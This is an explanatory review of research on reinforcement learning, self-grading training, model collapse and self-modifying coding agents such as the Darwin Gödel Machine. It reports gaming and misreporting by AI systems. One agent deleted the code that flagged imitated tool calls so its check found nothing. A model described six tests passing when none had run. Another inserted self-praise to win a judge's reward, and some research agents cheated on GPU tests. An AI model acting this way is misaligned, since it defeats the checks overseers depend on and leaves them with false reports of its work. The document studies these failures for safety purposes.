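The base model could have reached some correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems the model solved. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

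The evidence that training removes abilities is less consistent than the evidence that it fails to add them. At 150 steps, three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems. A later replication, *What Broke & Why* (2026), calls the crossover "the whole story", but the fall it reports in pass@64, from 66.7% to 63.3%, amounts to one problem on a 30-problem test.

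Other work supports the view that training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 word problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training came from putting answers in the expected format, although 2,000 further steps modestly improved reasoning.

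### Results that go beyond the starting model

The best-known counterexample is ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues that ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on a wide mix of tasks. According to Strozzi, pass@k rose at every k, and the trained model solved problems that the base model had failed on every attempt, including graph-colouring puzzles larger than any in training.

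Strozzi doubts that such zeros are strong evidence that a model can't solve a task. In the string experiment, some types of task looked impossible because the test included only three to five examples of each, and the model failed them all. On larger samples of the same types, it solved between 5% and 38%. The same caution applies to repeated attempts at a single problem. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

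This is a good reason to be careful with the word "never", but it doesn't explain away ProRL's results. Going from one success in a thousand attempts at a problem to regular success is a large improvement. An increase in pass@k at every value of k is also the opposite of what Strozzi and Yue and colleagues found.

In a more recent example, *AuXSpec* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what a program should do. The trained model solved more problems than its starting version at every number of attempts per problem (k) up to 256. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of about 300 problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting version. It solved 33 problems that the starting version failed, and failed only one that the starting version solved. The gap narrowed as k grew, partly because the trained model had few problems left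 to solve. Still, the result shows that a gain in pass@1 doesn't always lower pass@k at large k.

Self-trained verification addresses a different limit, the plateau at which ordinary reinforcement learning stops helping. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, noticed that a model that can't find the flaw in its own solution often can when given a correct one for comparison. They used this to train a verifier, by having one copy of the model criticise attempts with access to the reference solution and training another copy to produce the same criticism without it.

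Next they trained an 8-billion-parameter model that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve to revise its work in response to the verifier's comments. The reward still depended on whether the final answer was correct. The model's first attempts also improved, even with no verifier present. Its score rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same number of extra steps of ordinary training produced no improvement.

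Some of this doesn't depend on reference solutions. When the model criticised itself during training and never saw one, its average first-attempt score still rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% for the full method. (Loops with no outside check at all are a separate matter, since this one still checked final answers.)

This clearly passed a training plateau in pass@1, which is different from passing the limit of what the starting model can reach with many attempts. Wu and Raghunathan found that pass@k generally improved over the first ten rounds of revision, which is a good sign. But that result measures the effect of revising answers, and doesn't compare the trained model's first attempts with the starting model's at large k. They also ran only one iteration of training, so nobody knows whether a second would gain more or less than the first.

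### Why the experiments disagree

How a method treats failed attempts probably matters most. Strozzi's loop discards wrong answers, so a task that the model never solves can't influence training. DeepSeek's scoring method has nearly the same weakness, because a group of answers with none correct produces no training signal. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model would need to learn from exactly these unsolved problems to extend its range.

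They avoided this by having a teacher write worked solutions to about 20 carefully chosen problems in each of three rounds. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. This is strong evidence that a little outside information helps a lot, but a model that learns from a teacher is no longer bootstrapping. Yue and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale, when a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every k.

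However, a teacher may not be essential. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training does create new abilities, but that accompanying losses hide them. They note that training uses few attempts per problem. If a model gets one answer in eight right, its estimated chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still crowd out other strategies.

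Some problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable early in training, but the model stopped being able to solve a larger number that it had solved before. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts were wrong, giving each wrong answer a fixed penalty so that failures still provided a training signal. Without a teacher, this raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks they tried. A refined version of the method solved 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 after ordinary training. It roughly matched the base model on three other benchmarks, so the method has expanded the range of problems the model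 can solve, but only slightly so far.

Training length can't be the whole explanation. ProRL trained for much longer than Strozzi, but longer training made the narrowing worse in the experiments of Yue and colleagues and of Chen, Zheng and colleagues. A penalty for drifting from the reference copy isn't enough either, since Yue and colleagues tried one and got a much lower pass@128. ProRL combined such a penalty with resets of the reference copy and a wider range of tasks. Any of these could have made the difference, and *What Broke & Why* lists them without testing them.

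What the starting model was trained on also matters. *AuXSpec* cites ProRL's finding that long training expands a model's range most where the model starts out weak. Base models have been trained on an enormous amount of school and contest mathematics, so the loop may find few new strategies there. Unusual puzzles and formal specifications leave more strategies to discover.

### Was DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gain new ability?

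Much of the improvement probably came from making existing abilities more reliable. The base model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, so it had plenty of correct answers to learn from. The model's habit of stopping to recheck its work, which DeepSeek presented as an "aha moment", was less new than it looked. Base models already backtrack and check their work, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which treats the wider debate as still open.

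But DeepSeek's training had some of the features that set ProRL apart, including thousands of steps and regular replacement of the reference copy. The closest evidence comes from *Ring-Zero*, in which Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in training, then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as a short phase of discovery followed by a long phase of sharpening. If DeepSeek-R1-Zero followed the same course, it gained some new ability early, and most of the later rise in its score came from greater reliability.

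Ring-Zero also shows how much the results of this loop depend on scale. After the first stage of training, the trillion-parameter model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026, while a 104-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 65.3%. A larger base model has more ability for the loop to amplify, so a company that scales up its models also gets more from each run of the loop.

The line between new and old abilities is less clear than the debate suggests. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the untrained model would fail at any number of attempts. This standard is too strict to be useful, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability and so would eventually produce almost any solution if given unlimited attempts. By the same standard, AlphaGo Zero learned nothing new, because its first random network could have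 played a perfect game by luck.

Each round of AlphaGo Zero's training made some rare good moves common, which let the next round find moves that had been extremely unlikely before. Language models seem to build on earlier rounds in this way much less. Yue and colleagues suggest this is because there are so many possible texts that a model has to rely on patterns from its human training data, and most departures from those patterns produce nonsense and earn no reward.

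### Rare abilities and safety tests

Making an existing ability reliable can be as serious for safety as creating a new one. Suppose a model succeeds at some dangerous task once in 64 attempts. A tester who tries eight times will miss the ability 88% of the time, and one who tries 64 times will still miss it more than a third of the time. If further training raises the success rate to 60%, the model can do the task routinely, but the company may have already reported, based on earlier tests, that it can't.

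How much a model's reliability changes the danger depends on whether the user can check the result. Someone who wants to break into a computer can often see whether an attack worked, so 64 quick attempts may be as good as one reliable attempt. Someone following instructions for a dangerous experiment may get only one try and have no safe way to tell good instructions from bad, so the danger depends mostly on reliability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes the corresponding point that, on harmless problems, repeated attempts find solutions that a single attempt usually misses.

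Better reliability can also produce sudden gains on long tasks. If a task has ten steps and every step must be right, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete the task about 0.6% of the time. At 95% per step, it will complete the task about 60% of the time. The success rate rises about a hundredfold, even though no single step involves a new ability.

The exact verifier offers little protection here because it checks only whether an answer is right. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. For the later DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered performance. A company that cared only about scores would have had a reason to omit that reward, and its model would have been harder for people to supervise.

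Testers can at least anticipate amplification. If training only makes existing abilities reliable, they can sample the starting model many times to get a rough upper limit on what the trained model will do in a few attempts. This would have worked in Strozzi's experiment, where the starting model's pass@64 was well above the trained model's pass@8. It would have failed for the model in *AuXSpec*, which could solve 33 problems after training that it had not solved in 256 attempts each before training.

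## Language models that grade their own answers

A language model can train on its own answers even when nobody can check them. The model, or a copy of it, scores each answer, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this self-rewarding training. It is appealing because expert labels are expensive and, as Yang and colleagues point out, human feedback becomes less informative as models approach human ability. But without an outside check, training pushes the model towards whatever the scorer scores highly, and the scorer has many of the same weaknesses as the model.

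### Ways for a model to score itself

The simplest method is a majority vote, in which the model answers a question many times and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of 15 attempts is then right about 79% of the time. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) relies on the vote's advantage over a single answer and predicts that training will help for as long as that advantage lasts. But if the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 21% of the time, and training on it makes the model worse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not that answer is correct.

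A model can also easily earn a reward for agreement by giving the same wrong answer every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions with this reward. By step 846, it worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer, and it also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts agreed, so it earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three Qwen models declined sharply when trained with voting, while a variant that also used rephrased questions stayed stable.

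Another method skips the vote and rewards each answer according to the probability the model already gives it. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that the influence of a poor starting model then fades exponentially over repeated rounds. But their proof uses an odd definition of failure, based on confidence rather than correctness. A model fails if it gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less, so a model that is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia would count as a success.

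Researchers have reported gains from self-rewarding training but disagree about when to expect them. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls the question unsettled and notes that some gains may come from test questions leaking into the training data, or from rewards unrelated to correctness.

### The solver-verifier gap

Self-grading should help most when a model is better at judging answers than at producing them. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into equations that predict how much the model will improve.

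The model's uncertainty is used to measure both its solving and its verifying ability. Uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives an answer, and lower uncertainty stands for greater ability. Solver uncertainty, U_s, is the average for single answers to many questions. For verifier uncertainty, U_v, the model writes 16 answers to each question and scores them. The procedure drops the low-scoring answers and, from the rest, keeps the one with the least uncertainty for its length. U_v is the average uncertainty of the kept answers. The model then trains on them.

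The gap is G = U_s − U_v, and the theory assumes that it drives both abilities:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t counts passes through the training data, α and β set how quickly the solver and verifier improve, and k and b are constants that relate the size of the gap to the speed of improvement. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b)

If α is larger than β, the solver catches up with the verifier, and the solution is

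G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) · e^(−k(α−β)t)

where G₀ is the gap at the start. The gap shrinks quickly at first and then more and more slowly, until it approaches b/k. At that point kG − b is zero, so both abilities stop improving. The answers that the verifier picks are no longer different enough from the model's ordinary answers to teach it anything.

The solver's uncertainty falls by a total of

α/(α − β) · (G₀ − b/k)

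Suppose α is twice β, b/k is 4, and uncertainty starts at 100 for the solver and 80 for the verifier. The solver's uncertainty falls by 32, to 68, and the verifier's falls by 16, to 64, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 to 4. If the verifier's uncertainty had started at 90, the solver's would have fallen by only 12.

This model rules out a sudden gain because improvement is fastest at the start. But that result depends on α being larger than β, which Sun and colleagues assume rather than derive. If the verifier improved as fast as the solver, the gap would stay constant and progress would continue at a steady rate. If the verifier improved faster, the gap would grow exponentially and progress would keep accelerating.

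### How well the equations fit

Sun and colleagues trained four small models on their own selected answers, mostly to mathematics problems, for ten passes through the data. The predicted curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and also fitted the other models well. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on its training problems rose from 30% to 45% for MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 73% to 89% for GSM8K, a set of word problems.

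The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a curve with an adjustable start, end and speed will fit almost anything that falls smoothly and levels off. The curve also describes uncertainty, not accuracy. Accuracy usually rose as uncertainty fell, with a correlation stronger than −0.8 in 20 of 24 combinations of model, task and scoring method, but the two were almost unrelated for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH. When the models graded answers as true or false, two of them eventually became less accurate on MATH while their uncertainty kept falling. They were growing more confident in wrong answers, which counts as progress in the equations.

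Outside answers raised the limit only where they were more accurate than the model's own selections. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. This added 3.4 points to the final MATH score of Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model. On GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3's answers were less accurate than Llama's own selections, the final score fell by 0.8 points. It made little difference whether the outside answers came early or late in training.

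### Training on small puzzles and testing on larger ones

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) compared self-grading directly with training on true answers. They used logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver works out who is which from what each person says. A puzzle with three people has 8 possible arrangements, and one with eight people has 256.

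The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 model was both generator and verifier. It wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. An answer counted as good if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable and as bad if at least 60% were unfavourable. The researchers discarded the rest. Training then made the good answers more likely relative to the bad ones. The training puzzles had two or three people, while the test puzzles had up to eight.

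| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One self-graded round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Three self-graded rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| One round with true answers | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| One self-graded round, then one with true answers | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |

Self-grading clearly helped, even on puzzles larger than any in training, but one round with true answers beat three self-graded rounds. Adding puzzles with four or five people to the second round did not close the gap. The model then reached 44.8% by grading itself and 53.3% with true answers.

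Successive self-graded rounds raised the score by 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points, and this levelling off matches the gap equations. The 0.8-point gain is doubtful because it comes from the best of four verifier thresholds. With the threshold at 60% in every round, the third round lowered the score from 43.3% to 42.5%. The share of puzzles the model could solve within 32 attempts stayed near 78%, so the rounds amplified the model's existing ability rather than compounding.

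The verifier was at first only slightly better than chance. Given 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. After one round of training, it accepted 31 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. The verifier had improved along with the solver, which is necessary for gains to compound, but the gains still faded.

Larger versions of Gemma were better at grading their own answers. The 1-billion-parameter version accepted right and wrong answers about equally often, and self-grading lowered its score at three of the four thresholds. The 12-billion-parameter version rose from 47.5% to 52.8% when the verifier commented on answers and the generator revised them. One round with true answers raised it to 53.6%, only slightly higher. The Gemma results are the best evidence here that scaling strengthens self-grading, but they cover only one model family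 and one kind of puzzle. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 2 points from self-grading, compared with 13 from true answers.

Revision can also introduce errors. In a sample of 100 answers from the 4-billion-parameter version, one round of comments corrected 27 wrong answers but made 12 right ones wrong. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites similar results for programs, and adds that models correct themselves much better when they can run the code.

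Qi and colleagues also tried self-grading on a broader set of 20,000 problems, including proofs and science questions that no program could mark. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition mathematics rose only from 75.8% to 77.4%. Doubling the training data brought little further improvement and lowered two other scores. The researchers suspect that the verifier failed to distinguish sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning, although they could not rule out other causes.

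### Model collapse

Training each model on the previous model's output can also destroy information, a problem called model collapse. Rare patterns disappear first. If a pattern occurs in one text in 10,000, a sample of 5,000 texts has about a 61% chance of missing it, which would leave the next model with no examples to learn it from.

*Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift* (2026), an engineer's blog post, credits a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues with demonstrating this effect and uses a simulation to illustrate it. A program draws 60 numbers from a bell curve, estimates the curve's mean and variance from them, and draws the next 60 from the estimated curve. Each round multiplies the expected variance by 59/60, so about half is left after 40 rounds, and the variance eventually falls to zero.

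Real data helps a great deal. In the post's example, if six of the 60 numbers in each round come from the true curve, the expected variance settles at about 92% of its true value. The post is therefore too pessimistic when it claims that mixing in about 10% real data merely slows the collapse. Language is much more complicated than a bell curve, though, so 10% may not be enough for language models. Pu and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between replacing old data with generated data, which loses rare patterns, and adding generated data to the real data, which keeps them available.

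Filtering a model's own output helps only if the filter detects the right thing. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code-writing models for five rounds on their own programs, with no fresh human code. Depending on the run, they kept every program, only those that compiled, only those that met fixed rules on length and repetition, or only the quarter the model rated highest. Every run ended below its starting point. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, for example, fell from 37.2% on HumanEval+, a programming test, to 4.3% with no filter, 9.8% with the compile check and 12.2% with self-review.

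Song and colleagues explain how self-review can become useless. Let p be the probability that the model writes a given program and r the probability that the reviewer accepts it. The program's share of the filtered data is

q = p · r / Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate. If r is the same for everything the model tends to write, then r equals Z and q equals p. The reviewer has changed nothing, even if it rejects three quarters of the programs. Qwen came close to this in the last round, when 32.0% of the programs that passed self-review ran successfully, compared with 33.4% with no review and 89.8% with the compile check.

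They conclude that stable training needs outside checks, but their own results support this only weakly. Self-review gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. The outside checks never tested whether a program did its job, and a program that compiles can still be wrong. The experiment mainly shows that weak filters of either kind don't prevent collapse. The loops in the previous section are better evidence for outside checks, because they checked whether answers were correct and did improve their models.

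A model's own review could still replace an outside one if the two agreed closely enough. Song and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the training data self-review can distort. If the two reviewers' acceptance probabilities never differ by more than 5 percentage points, and the outside reviewer would accept half of the model's output, the limit is 10%. If the outside reviewer would accept only a tenth, the limit rises to 50%, so small errors of judgement matter most on the problems the model finds hardest.

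### What the scorer passes on

Self-grading can strengthen a scorer's preferences as well as its mistakes. The kind of training that Fu and colleagues analyse multiplies the odds of an answer by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose 1% of a model's answers flatter the user, and the scorer rates them highly enough to double their odds in each round. Flattering answers would make up about 7% of the total after three rounds, 24% after five and 91% after ten. An overseer who looked only at the first few rounds would probably see little to worry about.

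*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. Its developers were training a model to predict how a computer environment would respond to an agent, with another model as the judge. The model learned to insert praise for itself into its predictions, which raised its score without making them more accurate. In response, the developers tied part of the reward to fixed rules that praise could not influence. (Agents that can edit their own code have more direct ways to cheat.)

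A scorer that changes during training can hide the problem. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which the grader and the system it graded developed together. After the researchers removed the fixed reference points, the grader passed almost every report. In another experiment, a model that wrote problems and a model that solved them increasingly agreed on wrong answers. In both cases, the internal results made the work look better than it was.

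Even harmless-looking training can weaken safety behaviour, as in the experiments that Pu and colleagues cite. A developer who tests only the first model may therefore miss the change.

### Writing, advice, policy and ethics

In mathematics and programming, developers can detect when a self-grading loop has gone wrong by setting aside some problems with known answers and checking whether the grades the model gives its own answers still match its results. Sun and colleagues could recognise growing confidence in wrong answers only because they had the correct answers to compare against.

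Writing has no correct answer to check against, but readers can react to it quickly. A model that grades its own writing can use only its own preferences, which may favour length, polish or a confident tone over substance. Choosing the most common response by vote would make this worse, because good writing is often uncommon.

Advice is hard to grade because its results can take a long time to appear. Someone who asks whether to change careers may need years to find out how the choice went, and will never know how the alternative would have gone. A self-improvement loop could complete many rounds before this evidence arrived.

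People also disagree about what makes a good answer to questions of policy and ethics. Pu and colleagues note that even when humans provide the labels, the ranking of models depends on who took part and how the researchers combined their preferences. Self-grading favours the views the model already expresses most often. If a model gives one side of a moral question 60% of the time, voting will push it towards giving that side every time, even though nobody has shown that the other side is wrong.

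A loop that covers all these fields could therefore improve a model unevenly. The engineer's blog post describes a 2026 framework called SAHOO, in which a model can get better at writing code while becoming less truthful, because factual accuracy is harder to keep stable than formal skill. This account is second-hand, but it fits the rest of the evidence. The loop keeps gains that something outside the model can check, but nothing corrects the drift in other fields.

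Self-grading therefore seems unlikely to produce a sudden gain in judgement about policy or ethics. Even on logic puzzles, which have right answers, it levelled off within two or three rounds. Scaling is more likely to help, if larger models really are better judges of their own work. The greater risk from self-grading is that a model's answers to disputed questions gradually become more uniform and more certain while the scores it gives itself keep rising. A developer could check for this by collecting a few hundred verdicts from people who disagree with one another, keeping them out of training, and comparing each new model against them.

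## Agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

An AI coding agent can rewrite its own scaffold, and the rewritten agent can then attempt the next rewrite. This can make the agent more capable without changing its language model.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the DGM, the best-known agent that rewrites its own code. "Gödel Machine" refers to a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for a real AI agent, so the DGM makes a change and tests the result. "Darwin" refers to its growing archive of variants, any of which can become the parent of a new one.

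### How the DGM works

The first agent consists of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The editing tool is crude and can only overwrite a whole file. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Each round has four steps:

1. The DGM picks a parent from the archive.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
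3. The parent adds the improvement to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to 200.

The main run used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, with hidden tests to check the solutions. The o1 model also saw the hidden tests for the failed task, so answers could have leaked into the agent's code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this.

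The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the DGM is slightly more likely to pick the weaker one. This keeps it from putting all its effort into one promising line. The ancestors of the best agent included two that scored worse than their own parents.

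### What self-modification contributed

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. This was about level with the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might have made, such as letting the agent replace a single passage instead of a whole file, or having it make several attempts and pick the best.

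Three comparison runs help to separate the causes:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, unmodified | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the unimproved first agent wrote all the modifications, the score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 when improved agents could write them. Most of the gain therefore came from trying many changes and testing them, which any automated search could do. Letting improved agents write the changes added the other 11 points and raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%. This higher share is direct evidence that the improved agents were better at modifying agents.

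The comparison slightly favors the DGM. All versions ran for the same number of rounds, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues estimate that the full run cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. The cheaper versions might have performed closer to the full DGM with the same budget.

### An agent that removed the evidence

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used the DGM on the problem of imitated tool calls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its supposed result as plain text, without running anything. In one log it described six tests passing when it had run none. To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold mark real tool calls with special labels. If those labels appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

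One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with genuine countermeasures, such as deleting fake tool calls from the output. Another, agent 114, scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had removed the code that added the labels. The model then had no labels to imitate, so the scoring program detected no fake calls, although the underlying problem remained.

This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The agent had instructions not to change the labels and could not see the scoring functions. Hiding those functions helped, since the researchers saw more of this behaviour when agents could read them. But an agent that controls its own logs can defeat a check that depends on them, even if it cannot read the check. AlphaGo Zero could not raise its score this way under the rules of Go.

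### How long the newer loops kept improving

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a progression from the DGM to the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which favours parent agents whose descendants do well, and to Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Three systems from autumn 2026 extend the idea in other ways.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites the scaffold of an agent that does machine-learning research. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, which rewrites a coding agent without testing it on any tasks along the way. Recursa (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changes only the written instructions, skills and memories that an agent uses. None of the three systems changes the model's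 weights.

| System | How long gains continued | Result on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE² | Seven accepted changes among 99 proposals, the last at step 85 | Better on four other benchmarks |
| ELITE | Five accepted updates in ten rounds, two of which lowered the score | Up 9.3 and 5.3 points on two other coding benchmarks |
| Recursa | Best after round 2 with one model and round 1 with another, out of five | Up 25 and 11 points on legal tasks kept out of training |

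AIDE² kept improving the longest. Its grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778 in eight days, passing the 0.749 achieved by an agent that people had developed over two years. It accepted changes at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which showed no sign of improvements coming faster over time. Two other runs accepted only two and four changes.

ELITE made most of its gains in a single update. In each round it makes seven separate changes to the same parent agent, and the model reads the seven new programs and writes one agent that combines the compatible parts. In the run that Ren and colleagues analysed, the first accepted update raised the score on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four updates together added only 5 points.

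Recursa's gain was mainly in reliability. In its tasks, an agent searches thousands of files from a fictional law firm, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion in a marking scheme. With one model, the share of complete passes rose from 30% to 55%, while the average share of criteria met rose only from 80.0% to 84.1%. A few corrections per answer turned many near misses into passes. The 55% is probably slightly inflated, because Zhu and colleagues appear to have chosen round 2 by its test score. Round 1 had done better on the training tasks but reached only 48% on the test tasks.

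A fixed model probably explains much of this levelling off. Rewriting a scaffold can remove obstacles such as a clumsy editing tool or an overlong prompt, but once they are gone, the model sets the limit. A better model raises that limit immediately. Ren and colleagues gave the DGM's starting scaffold a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it solved 64% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks before any self-modification. The 2025 DGM had reached 50% after 80 rounds. The samples differ, but about a year and a half of progress in models apparently improved performance more than the DGM's two weeks of self-modification did.

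### Whether the gains carried over

The original DGM's gains carried over to some new settings and barely to others. The agent that had improved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. The agent that had improved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. When the researchers swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved SWE-bench scaffold raised the model's SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the improved Polyglot scaffold raised its Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

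When Ren and colleagues reran the DGM with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it gained 26.7 points on the tasks used to select agents but lost about a point on each of two other benchmarks. ELITE gained almost as much on the selection tasks and did better than the DGM on the other two benchmarks. It had no access to task scores, so it couldn't tailor itself to the test. A variant of ELITE that kept each round's highest scorer reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but fell from 64% to 62% on Polyglot. That variant had only one run, but its results fit the pattern expected from overfitting, where a system learns features specific to its test.

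AIDE² has a partial defence against this. The research agent sees one set of scores while it works on a task, but the loop selects agents using a second, hidden set. The gains extended to an unfamiliar field, optimising the core of a weather-forecasting model. Reward hacking also fell, although the loop didn't select for this. On 38 tests with code for graphics chips, it fell from 21 cases (55%) to 12 (32%). The human-designed agent cheated in about 15, so the improvement is much clearer over the starting agent than over the human-designed one.

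### Did better agents become better at improving agents?

In the main AIDE² run, the human-designed agent wrote all the rewrites. The agent being improved never did any of the editing, so the run could not show improvements compounding.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test". The best agent from the first 50 steps drove the loop in three new runs, and the human-designed agent drove it in three others from the same starting point. After 50 steps, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The self-improved agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps, while the human-designed agent took about 40. But six runs are too few to rule out luck, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

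The DGM's comparison runs give more reason to think that improvements compound, but its first agent was deliberately basic, so it had much more room to get better at editing, whereas AIDE² was competing against a strong, mature agent. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) likewise concludes that existing systems have not yet turned progress on research tasks into lasting gains in the ability to improve.

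### A model that edits its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes self-rewriting, a method in which a model changes its own weights directly. The researchers gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model access to its weights, its marked answers to mathematics problems and a way to run test versions of itself. The model could not use ordinary training, so it had to work out which weights to change and write a short program to change them.

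Its best edit added 0.5 to one group of settings throughout the model and raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. Fewer answers hit the length limit after the edit. The unedited model sometimes found the right result and then repeated itself until it reached that limit, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. This is amplification, since the edit mostly helped the model finish answers it could already work out.

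Fan and colleagues report that accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions, but every session began with the original weights, so no edited model ever edited itself. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted it in the other three, and each submitted edit replaced the last. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a loop in which an edit stays if it helps on held-out problems, and the edited model then writes the next one.

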